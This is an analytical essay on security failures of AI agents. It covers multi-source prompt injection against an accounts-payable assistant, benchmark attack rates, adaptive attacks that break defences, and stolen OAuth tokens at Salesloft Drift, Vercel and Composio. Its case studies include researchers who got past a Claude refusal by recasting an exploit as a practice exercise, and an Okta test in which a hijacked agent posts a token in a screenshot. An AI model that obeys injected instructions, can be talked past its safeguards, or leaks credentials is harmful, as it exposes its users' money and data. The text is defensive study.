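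Another scenario splits the attack across several sources. The agent reads a calendar note with an instruction to work through a to-do list. One item on the list is to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker, and another is to send a deposit to the emergency contact. Each request looks like ordinary office work, so a filter that examined them separately would be unlikely to block any of them.

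### No boundary between instructions and data

Many security engineers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a place meant for data, such as a web form, and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison encourages false hopes of a complete fix.

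Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text). A recruiter's instruction to assess a CV and an instruction hidden in the CV reach the model in the same form. Labels and training can teach the model to favour the recruiter's instruction, but they do not guarantee that it will ignore the hidden one.

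David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. For the accounts-payable assistant, that includes making payments of up to $50,000 each. He argues that ordinary software should limit what the agent can do, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too great. He also mentions a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had read.

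Models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so nobody can guarantee that they will resist injection, but that doesn't tell us how often they fail. Human clerks lack such a boundary too, and they mostly don't follow orders in strangers' letters. David C claims only that there is "a good chance" that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Finding out how reliable a model can become without this boundary requires measurement.

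### How often injection succeeds

Published attack success rates range from 0% to over 95%, largely because the tests differ in where attackers can place text and how hard they try.

Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker that could revise each attack up to ten times against one agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. They then replayed the successful attacks unchanged against other agents. A program checked the state of the simulated services, for example whether money had moved, to determine whether an attack had worked. Using only attacks that had already succeeded raises the success rates, but not adapting them to each new agent lowers the rates, so the results are neither a worst case nor an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

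In 1,998 tasks with an honest user and an outside attacker, attack success rates ranged from 17.7% to 55.7% among the seven agents that could complete at least three-quarters of ordinary tasks. The range was wider in the finance tasks, which are the closest to the accounts-payable assistant's work. There, 7.1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.5, and 60.0% succeeded against an agent built with Google's development kit, running Gemini 3 Pro.

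These totals combine several attack routes. Attacks placed only in outside content, such as mail, succeeded in 19.7% of cases with Sonnet 4.5, 22.2% with GPT-5.4 and 26.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks generally succeeded more often when the attacker could alter the descriptions of the agent's tools or its skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work. Attacks through skill files succeeded in 83.3% of cases with both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat mail as coming from outside but trust text that is part of their own set-up.

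They also conclude that, for most agents, the software around the model matters more than the model, but changing the model had the larger effect in their tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% in OpenClaw, another agent framework, a difference of 11 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw lowered the rate by a further 18 points, to 17.7%. They also credit OpenClaw with resisting altered tool descriptions, citing an attack success rate of 21.1%, but that rate was measured with GPT-5.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same framework, it was 63.8%. A firm choosing an agent would have to test the combination of model and software it planned to use.

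Developers' own tests of newer models show much lower attack success rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5, which an attacker defeated in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with up to fifteen. The fifteen-attempt figure was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison. A 0.2% rate is still not negligible, because sending an email costs almost nothing. A thief who sent one hostile invoice to each of 1,000 firms whose assistants failed at this rate could expect to succeed at two.

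Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat's 2026 report on Anthropic's published tests. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, the chance would have passed 78% by the eighth. The much slower rise suggests that an attack succeeds quickly in some situations but keeps failing in others, however often it is repeated.

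Tests by other researchers give less reassuring results for recent models. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with planted pop-ups and similar distractions. Direct prompt injection, which it defines as attack text in the user's own prompt, still succeeded in 32.5% and 32.9% of cases respectively. Because the text was in the user's prompt, these figures are a poor guide to the danger from hostile mail. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested programming agents that controlled robots, including agents running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Instructions hidden in emails, vendor updates and the output of device software succeeded between 81.82% and 90.91% of the time. These percentages equal nine and ten successes out of eleven, so each is probably based on very few cases.

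### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker didn't try very hard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, but many had used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead scored each attack and used the score to improve the next one, reaching success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

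Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, were far weaker against new attacks than against fixed ones. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search for attacks raised the rates above 95% for both defences. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One attack from the automated search presented the harmful steps as something the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's task does little against this, because the attack makes the harmful steps seem necessary for that task.

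Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internal workings. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They also used different test procedures for different defences, so their results cannot be used to rank them. The results do show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is not evidence that a defence will hold against someone who studies it. For this reason, Anthropic's fifteen-attempt figures are more informative than single-attempt ones, but an attacker with an automated search can make many more than fifteen attempts.

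### Does a successful injection count as misaligned behaviour?

One view is that the model is at fault because it has acted against its user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues similarly define prompt injection as an attempt to turn a system away from the user's intent. Experiments by Chen and colleagues add a stronger reason. Almost all the agents refused harmful goals that were stated openly, so the models could recognise such goals as harmful, yet they often served them when the attacker disguised the request. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 also suggests that developers can reduce the failure by changing the model, and therefore that the model is at least partly at fault.

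The opposite answer is that the system failed. David C argues that a designer who connects a language model to both strangers' mail and a payment service is relying on a separation that the model does not have. The surrounding software can also make a model's refusal come too late. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software carry out a harmful action and then refuse it. They suspect that this happens because the software sends tool calls in batches, which gives the model little opportunity to consider each call's consequences. These cases also show no sign that the model has a harmful goal of its own. The assistant that sends $2,500 to the attacker seems to treat the payment as something its user wanted.

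The first answer is the better one for the $2,500 payout, because the inputs contained enough to make a careful assistant ask the user before paying. Failing to ask was an error of judgement and gives no evidence of hostile aims, so injection rates don't measure how many models secretly oppose their users. The assistant's error also doesn't excuse the firm, which could have withheld payment authority from a task that needed only email and customer records.

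### Where the comparison with the compiler fails

Hardy's compiler followed an exact rule and wrote its debugging output to whatever file the customer named. An agent interprets language, so both the failure and its remedy are different.

The compiler would have overwritten BILL every time a customer named it. Once Tymshare had repaired the rule, a programmer could have confirmed from the code that the attack no longer worked. An agent, however, may refuse one message and obey a slightly different one, so its developers can only estimate a failure rate for the attacks they have tried. Unlike the compiler, an agent can notice that a request makes no sense and ask about it.

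The attacker also has more control over an agent than Hardy's customer had over the compiler. The customer could choose which file the compiler wrote to, but he could not make it do anything except compile his program and write its usual output. Text in an email can influence which tools an agent uses, in what order and for what purpose. The firm therefore has to consider every action the assistant's credentials allow, including those unrelated to invoices.

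Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler's code already determined which capability to use for each output. An agent has to make that choice itself, after reading text that may come from an attacker. Suppose the assistant had to state whose authority it was using for each payment, as the compiler did with Tymshare's new command. After reading the forged email exchange, it would name the user, because it would believe she had agreed. Designs such as CaMeL therefore use ordinary software to track where data came from and decide which tools may receive it.

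## Stolen tokens and keys: harm without the model

Designs such as CaMeL control the calls an agent makes, but a thief who has copied the agent's credential can call the service directly, because the service accepts requests from any program that presents a valid token. Suppose the thief breaks into the hosted platform that stores the accounts-payable assistant's mailbox tokens. The attack then takes four steps.

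1. He copies the refresh token for the mailbox.
2. He sends it to the mail provider's authorization server, which returns a new access token. If the server also requires the client to prove its identity, he needs the platform's client secret. The platform has to keep that secret somewhere too, so he may find both.
3. His own program attaches the access token to a request for every message in the mailbox.
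4. The mail provider accepts the token and sends him the messages.

No model receives these requests, so a firm that checked only the assistant's conversation records would find nothing unusual. The evidence is in the mail provider's log, where the thief's requests appear under the connector's name.

### Why a second factor and a new password may not help

The clerk's password and phone code together make up multi-factor authentication (MFA). The identity service checks them before it issues a token, so anyone who steals the token doesn't need the password or the code.

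Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) describes a campaign that stole session tokens, which are issued after sign-in and MFA. Huntress, the security company that tracked the campaign, found that many victims had opened fake sign-in pages. These pages relayed Microsoft's real page and MFA prompt to the victim, then kept the session token that Microsoft issued. The stolen tokens belonged to people, not agents, but an agent's OAuth token is also issued after sign-in. API keys avoid MFA altogether, since the program signs in as itself and no person is there to answer a prompt.

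A new password may not help either, because the service does not check the password when it receives a token. A service can cancel tokens when a user changes her password, so Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) goes too far when it lists surviving a password change among the general properties of OAuth tokens. But the clerk cannot assume that her service cancels them. She also has to look for anything the thief has added to her account. At 19 organisations in the Huntress campaign, the attacker removed the victim's MFA methods and registered a new one within three hours of first signing in. According to Huntress, this kind of access survives a password reset until somebody finds and removes the new method.

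### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a sales chat assistant owned by Salesloft. Customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep client records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store program code, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's later summary of the finished investigation does not explain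 it either.

The thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker counted the records in each Salesforce account, exported large volumes of them, and searched the results for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August the attacker also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues attribute none of this to a flaw in Salesforce, which received valid tokens and answered the requests. None of these reports attributes any part of the thefts to the Drift assistant.

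Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day, twelve days after the first known export, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, after finding the mailbox thefts, Google's analysts advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft also replaced the client keys that Drift used to identify itself, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It could not invalidate API keys, so customers who had used them to connect services had to revoke them at each service themselves.

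The number of victims is uncertain. The widely repeated figure of 700 comes from Austin Larsen of Google, who referred to "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", as Cyber Jill reports in *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably between the two, since some organisations will have lost data without announcing it and others may have been exposed without losing any.

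### From Context.ai to Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed a break-in that had begun at Context.ai, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

In June 2025, Context.ai launched a consumer product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai then held a token for part of Vercel's Google Workspace, the service where a company keeps its mail and documents. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that each company partly blames the other.

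Context.ai and Vercel agree on the intruder's route. The intruder entered Context.ai's AWS environment, and Context.ai says the intruder "likely" took OAuth tokens there and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the same person's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. The intruder then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and API keys. Customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back.

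Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, stopped it, hired investigators, notified one customer and closed the AWS environment. It realised only in April, partly from information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Closing the environment could not revoke any tokens already copied, and Context.ai does not say when the tokens were revoked. Vercel told affected customers to replace their exposed keys, later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, and declared the incident closed on 16 October.

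Signs of the breach may have appeared outside Vercel before the company announced it on 19 April. According to Trend Micro, a Vercel customer reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key, which he said existed only in his Vercel settings. This is one person's account, and it does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the breach to a Context.ai employee's computer, though this link is an inference. In February 2026 the computer was infected with Lumma, an infostealer, which is malware that collects saved passwords and sessions. The browsing history included searches for cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such malware. Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about stolen credentials, had no other infection at Context.ai on record and called it "highly probable"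 that this one gave the attacker access to the company.

The timing fits, and the infection may well have been the cause. But a database of infostealer infections cannot rule out phishing or a software flaw, and the stolen logins that Hudson Rock names are for Google Workspace, Supabase, Datadog and Authkit, not AWS. Hudson Rock also points to the employee's access to Context.ai's own projects on Vercel, whereas the two companies say the attack went through a Vercel employee's Google account. Trend Micro labels the infection "confirmed", citing Hudson Rock, CyberScoop and Context.ai, but CyberScoop attributes the claim to Hudson Rock, and Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention malware.

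The attacker's identity is also uncertain. Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered the stolen data for sale, but Larsen thought the seller was probably an imposter. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, citing the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel. A skilled person with good scripts might have shown both without AI.

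### Composio, May 2026

Composio is a hosted connector platform of the kind that holds the assistant's mailbox tokens. During its investigation, the company published an account of how an attacker broke in (Composio, 2026).

1. He tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until he gained a foothold in an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report connector failures.
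2. He abused the tool to gain elevated access to the automated systems that repair faulty connectors.
3. He registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Composio runs its customers' tools.
4. He combined these steps to gain further privileges, until he could run any code he chose inside the sandbox.

The monitoring tool was meant to watch and report, but it provided a route to systems that could make changes, so its authority was wider than its grant. A repair system is a valuable target because it needs permission to alter the connectors it fixes, and an automated one may alter them without a person approving each change.

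Composio does not establish whether any model misbehaved. An agentic tool presumably includes a language model, and the attacker may have given it instructions it should have refused. Or they may have exploited an ordinary flaw in the surrounding software, in which case the model may not have made any decisions. Composio does not say whether a model read the malicious tool definitions or they only carried code into the sandbox. The only language model that Composio clearly describes as doing harm is the one that generated the attack patterns.

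Once the attacker had users' tokens, he no longer needed Composio's agent. Composio's list of leaked connections adds up to 5,042, which the company says is about 0.3% of all active connections. GitHub accounts for 5,001 of them, Gmail for 12, and some two dozen other services for one to five each. The list includes several of Composio's own test accounts.

The evidence that the attacker took API keys is weaker. He "likely had access to" a temporary cache that held 5,241 of them, and Composio revoked them without confirming that he had taken any. Each key could expose more accounts than a GitHub token, which opens only one user's account, because a Composio API key identifies a business that builds on the platform and may have connected the accounts of many users. After the attack, Composio changed its software so that a request for a connection's details no longer returns the access token,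 even for customers who had turned off the setting that hides secrets.

Some of the stolen tokens gave access to further systems. The attacker had Gmail tokens belonging to Composio employees, and some of the company's auxiliary systems used magic links, which are sign-in links sent by email. The attacker could therefore request a link, read it in the employee's mailbox and sign in. Anyone able to read an employee's mail could enter any system that relied on that mailbox to identify the employee.

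Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Early on 23 May it warned that API keys might have leaked too, and eighteen hours later it began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May. Applications that still used those keys stopped working. On 25 May it disclosed that one of the leaked GitHub tokens was its own and gave access to its production code. It took its dashboard offline while it obfuscated the code, making it harder to read, so that the attacker could not use it to find new weaknesses.

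### Deleting a connection and revoking a token

After such a breach, a user may delete her connection in the platform's settings. This removes the platform's copy of the token, but the thief still has a copy, and the service that issued the token may still accept it. Composio warned its customers about this. To stop the thief, someone has to ask the issuing service to revoke the token so that it rejects every copy.

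Composio sent revocation requests for connections to about 100 services. It reported that revocation failed for under 5% of connections, because some services refuse the request. Google, for example, returns the message "token is not revocable" when a Workspace administrator approved the application for the whole organisation, or when someone has deleted or disabled the application's OAuth client. The token keeps working until an administrator removes the application in Google's own console.

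If 5,042 connections were about 0.3% of the total, Composio held roughly 1.7 million, so a share below 5% could still be as many as about 84,000. Composio does not make clear whether the 5% includes connections that use API keys, most of which it could not revoke either. Users have to replace these keys by creating a new one at the service and cancelling the old one. Composio also contacted more than 50 services so that they could find and revoke exposed credentials.

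Vercel warned customers that even if they deleted a project or their entire account, the stolen keys would still work at the databases and payment services that had issued them. Customers had to replace the keys before deleting anything, while they could still see which ones the project had used.

Revoking the first token does not revoke other credentials that the thief found with it. The Drift attacker searched Salesforce records for AWS keys, and those keys remained valid after Salesforce had rejected every Drift token. Trend Micro estimates that a typical Vercel project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. Not all of these are secrets, but the company has to check which ones are, then do the same for any system that those secrets unlock.

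All three companies found more exposed credentials after their first response. Salesloft's response first covered Salesforce connections and later every integration. Context.ai notified one customer in March and others in April. Composio's response expanded from GitHub tokens to all its customers' API keys within two days. A customer who waits for proof that a particular token has leaked is therefore likely to revoke it too late.

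### Many customers' tokens in one place

Drift, Context.ai and Composio each stored tokens for many unrelated users, so one break-in exposed accounts at many organisations. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, calls this kind of storage "OAuth hoarding". The company has a commercial interest in the criticism, but part of it is sound, because the more tokens a service stores, the more accounts one break-in can expose.

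Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 firms each store their own tokens and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. On average, thieves steal tokens from ten firms a year, and almost never from all of them. If the firms instead move their tokens to a shared platform that also has a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, and a break-in exposes everything, the average is still ten. But most years now have no victims, and about once a century all 1,000 firms are hit and need help at the same time.

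More generally, let *p* be the yearly chance of a break-in at a single firm, *P* the chance at the platform, and *f* the fraction of customers that a platform break-in exposes. Pooling lowers the average number of victims when *P* × *f* < *p*. A platform can employ security specialists whom a small firm could not afford, which lowers *P*, but a thief will work much harder for 1,000 firms' tokens than for one firm's, which raises *P*. The platform can reduce *f* by dividing its store so that a break-in reaches only part of it. The leaked connections at Composio were 0.3% of the total, although the API keys may have exposed more. The company does not explain what limited the loss.

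This comparison somewhat understates the risk of using a platform. Each firm still keeps an API key for the platform on its own computers, and a thief who takes that key may be able to use the firm's connections. Moving tokens to a platform therefore adds a new place to attack without entirely removing the old one. A platform can also expose an organisation that never chose it. After one Vercel employee signed up with a company that had no contract with Vercel, that company's systems held a token for Vercel's Workspace.

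Customers accept the risk because the platform maintains each connection for them, renewing tokens and adapting when a service changes its rules. The platform can also respond to a theft for many customers at once, as Salesloft did when it invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally. Customers with API keys had to deal with each service separately. A firm that ran its own connectors would not be exposed to a breach of a shared platform, but it would have to detect thefts itself and know how to revoke every token it held.

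### How quickly thieves use what they find

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who delegated much of their work to AI agents. The agents used ARTEX, an agentic framework for offensive security, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets that developers had left in their code. Anyone holding such a secret can act as the application within the organisation that uses it. In one case, five minutes passed between the search and the theft of data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the report. When requests to a cloud service failed, the agents changed their approach and succeeded.

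The five-minute figure comes from a single observed case, but other recent measurements are similar. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) gives results from the security company Elastic for 27 confirmed infostealer infections. The table compares these times with the responses in the three incidents.

| Case | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
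| Microsoft's observed case | Search on GitHub to theft from Key Vault | 5 minutes |
| Elastic's 27 infections | Infection to first login with stolen credentials | 8 minutes on average |
| Two victims in the Huntress campaign | MFA prompt to the attacker's use of the session | 4 and 12 minutes |
| Salesloft Drift | First known export to revocation of Salesforce tokens | 12 days |
| Context.ai | Stopping the intrusion to announcing the token theft | At least 19 days |
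| Composio | Start of the GitHub activity to check, to the deletion of older API keys | About 70 hours |

The intervals start and end at different events, so they do not give an exact ratio of attackers' speed to defenders'. For example, nobody has published how long after the theft Drift's tokens were first used. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between minutes and days.

Suppose a thief steals a newly issued access token that the accounts-payable assistant uses for a mailbox of 50,000 messages. He starts copying five minutes after the token is issued, at 1,000 messages a minute. If the firm revokes the token *T* minutes after issue, he has copied 1,000 × (*T* − 5) messages, up to the whole mailbox. Revocation at 30 minutes saves half the messages. By 55 minutes he has them all, five minutes before the one-hour token expires. The figures are illustrative, but even a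 fairly short lifetime can be too long for data that a thief can copy quickly. Revocation stops further access but cannot recover what he has already read.

Detection therefore has to be automatic and rely on signs other than the token itself, such as the address a request comes from. Salesloft published the internet addresses that Drift normally used and told customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. In the Huntress campaign, sign-ins from one of the attacker's addresses were blocked 1,052 times, all by access policies at four organisations. Checking addresses doesn't help if the thief can send requests from the platform's own computers, as someone running code in its sandbox might. A sudden export of thousands of records is another sign, but it appears only after the theft has begun. Mike Nichols of Elastic warns that when an attacker is behind an agent, its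 activity looks exactly like that of the employee who installed it.

Developers can also find exposed secrets before thieves do. GitHub scans the full history of public code for free and alerts the owner when it finds a credential. As Infobae explains, the owner must then replace the credential at once, because anyone who has copied it can still use it after it is removed from the history. Attackers' agents run the same kind of search, so an owner who doesn't read the alert until the next morning may be too late.

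A firm can revoke tokens automatically on weak evidence because a mistake does little harm. If the clerk's connector loses its token by mistake, she only has to sign in again, so the rule given earlier for holding payments favours revocation even when theft is unlikely. A platform is best placed to cancel thousands of stolen tokens at once, but it also has the strongest reason to wait until it is sure, because revoking every connection on slight suspicion would interrupt all its customers' work. The deletion of Composio's API keys interrupted the work of customers who had not replaced them in time.

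## Hijacked accounts: the agent obeys an impostor

A thief may take over the clerk's account with the assistant. For instance, he copies the session from her browser and types a request to pay his own invoice. The host treats the request as hers, and the model carries it out. Because the request goes through the model, the model has a chance to refuse it, which it wouldn't have if the thief stole a connector's token and sent it straight to the mail provider.

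A stolen assistant session also gives the thief more than a stolen mailbox token would. The token opens one mailbox, and he needs a program that can use it. The clerk's session gives him her mail, the ledger and the payment service, and he can ask for what he wants in plain English. He doesn't have to know which supplier has the largest unpaid bill, because the assistant can look it up.

The thief's requests are also harder for the outside services to detect. They come from the host's usual address with its usual credentials, so an address check that would catch a copied token wouldn't flag them. Any unusual address would appear earlier, when the thief's browser connects to the host.

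### Which account, which author, what permission

Authentication establishes which account a request comes from. Authorship is who actually wrote the request. Authorization determines whether the account is allowed to have the requested action carried out. The table shows all three for four illustrative requests to the accounts-payable assistant.

| Situation | Authenticated account | Author | Does the software permit it? |
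|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks the assistant to pay the $12,400 invoice | The clerk's | The clerk | Yes |
| The clerk asks for a single payment of $80,000 | The clerk's | The clerk | No, the limit is $50,000 |
| A thief in her session asks for a payment of $40,000 | The clerk's | The thief | Yes |
| The clerk asks for a summary of her mail, and one email tells the assistant to pay $40,000 | The clerk's | The clerk wrote the request, but a stranger wrote the instruction to pay | Yes |

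The host checks the account and the payment provider checks the limit, but no component checks who wrote the instruction. The host infers the author from the account, which works as long as nobody but the clerk can use her session.

Resistance to prompt injection does not protect against a thief who has taken over a clerk's account. A model that ignored every instruction in the emails it reads would still obey him, because his instructions arrive as user messages, just as the clerk's would.

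### From a help forum to OpenAI's private code

In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's coding agent through the company's public help forum. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) and *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) recount the steps from Hacktron's description.

1. The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used discussion program, and people can sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers found that it processed uploaded images with an outdated component. A fix existed, but nobody had marked it as a security fix, and it had not reached the version under the forum.
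2. On 25 July they used a specially made image to run their own code on the forum's server.
3. A weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. The account holders did not have to click on anything.
4. One of these accounts belonged to an OpenAI employee whose Codex environment had access to the company's private code on GitHub.
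5. Through that account they opened a pull request, a proposed change for other programmers to review. It affected only a README, a file that introduces a project to its readers. Then they stopped.

The researchers reached the private code less than 72 hours after first looking at the forum. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the exploit for the image component, while the researchers chose the target and found the weakness in the sign-in system.

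Without that weakness, the researchers would have controlled only a forum. The Hacker News notes that OpenAI has not publicly described it, and press accounts differ. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* says the researchers took session tokens from the forum's database and used them elsewhere because the forum did not isolate its sessions from other OpenAI services. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), a machine-written summary of a SecurityWeek report, attributes the access to sign-in tokens with excessive permissions. OpenAI's repair supports the second explanation. According to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens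 and sessions. The two accounts are compatible, because the researchers could have found the tokens on the forum's server and then discovered that they gave more access than they should have. Trent reports that, according to Hacktron, a break-in at any other service using the same sign-in would have had the same result.

Reports also differ on what the researchers read. Hacktron says they did not read OpenAI's source code. According to OffSeq, OpenAI's own review found limited read access to commits (saved sets of changes) and to information about the private repository, but no confirmed access to Slack messages. Both statements may be true, since opening a pull request is likely to load a little of this material. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, relays a claim by the Wall Street Journal's sources that the repository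 contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". A hostile intruder could have looked for these, but the claim does not show that Hacktron saw them. Deutscher also dates the events to June, which must be a mistake, because the working exploit depended on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July.

The test was only partly authorised, because testing the forum was outside the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 under the programme but told The Hacker News that the award covered the finding on its own side, not the actions against Discourse. The sources disagree on whether Hacktron had already notified OpenAI when it took over the employee's account. Deutscher says Hacktron first reported the flaw about three hours after the forum break-in and before the takeover, while Trent says it did so after the pull request.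 OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report.

### An ordinary request to Codex

Codex users point the agent at a codebase and give it tasks. One of its standard functions is to create pull requests through the user's connected GitHub account, as BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* explains. Hacktron's pull request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so more than a million other items came before it in that repository.

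None of these reports gives the wording of the request to Codex or mentions whether the model questioned it. But a small edit to a README would not have looked suspicious. The model could not have refused the intruders based on the request alone without also refusing the same edit from the employee.

Claude Opus at first refused to write an attack on a remote forum, according to Plumb, so the researchers set it to attack their own Discourse site as a hacking exercise. It succeeded after four hours, and they then broke into OpenAI's forum. The README request that used a hijacked account, by contrast, looked harmless from the start, so a model that judges requests by how dangerous they look will let it through even if it scrutinizes the exploit request.

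An intruder with worse intentions could have asked Codex to find and explain the most valuable parts of the code. Erik Avakian, a former government security chief whom Plumb interviewed, points out that coding agents can navigate a large codebase much faster than a human attacker. OpenAI keeps many projects in one repository, known as a monorepo. GitHub can require a colleague's approval before anyone merges a change, but it cannot limit an account to reading only some of a repository's directories.

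### Okta's test with a hijacked Telegram account

Okta, which sells identity management software, tested what happens when the impostor's request *does* look dangerous. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that many people control from their phones through a messaging service. In the main test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords and tokens. The attacker had taken over the Telegram account that the owner used to give the agent instructions.

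The attacker wanted an OAuth token. Models usually resist sending secrets through a chat, so he asked the agent to retrieve the token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised his caution and displayed the refresh token in a terminal window on the computer's screen. He then sent a reset command, which restarted the agent and erased its record of what it had done. Finally, he asked for a screenshot of the desktop, and the agent posted one in the Telegram chat with the token visible.

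The model rightly objected that a chat is a bad place for a secret. The attacker got past this objection by agreeing with it, and he never had to answer the more important question of whether he was the owner. Each request was also reasonable for a real owner, who may well want to see a token on his own screen or check his desktop from his phone. The requests were dangerous in combination, and the reset removed the evidence that connected them.

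A more careful model could still have done better at two points. Someone giving orders by phone may not be able to see the computer's screen, so asking for the token on screen was a little odd. The screenshot also contained the token, and an agent that examined the image before posting it might have noticed. Kirk and Daly do not say whether the model looked. Both clues were reasons to ask for confirmation by some other route, though neither would have proved that the user was an impostor.

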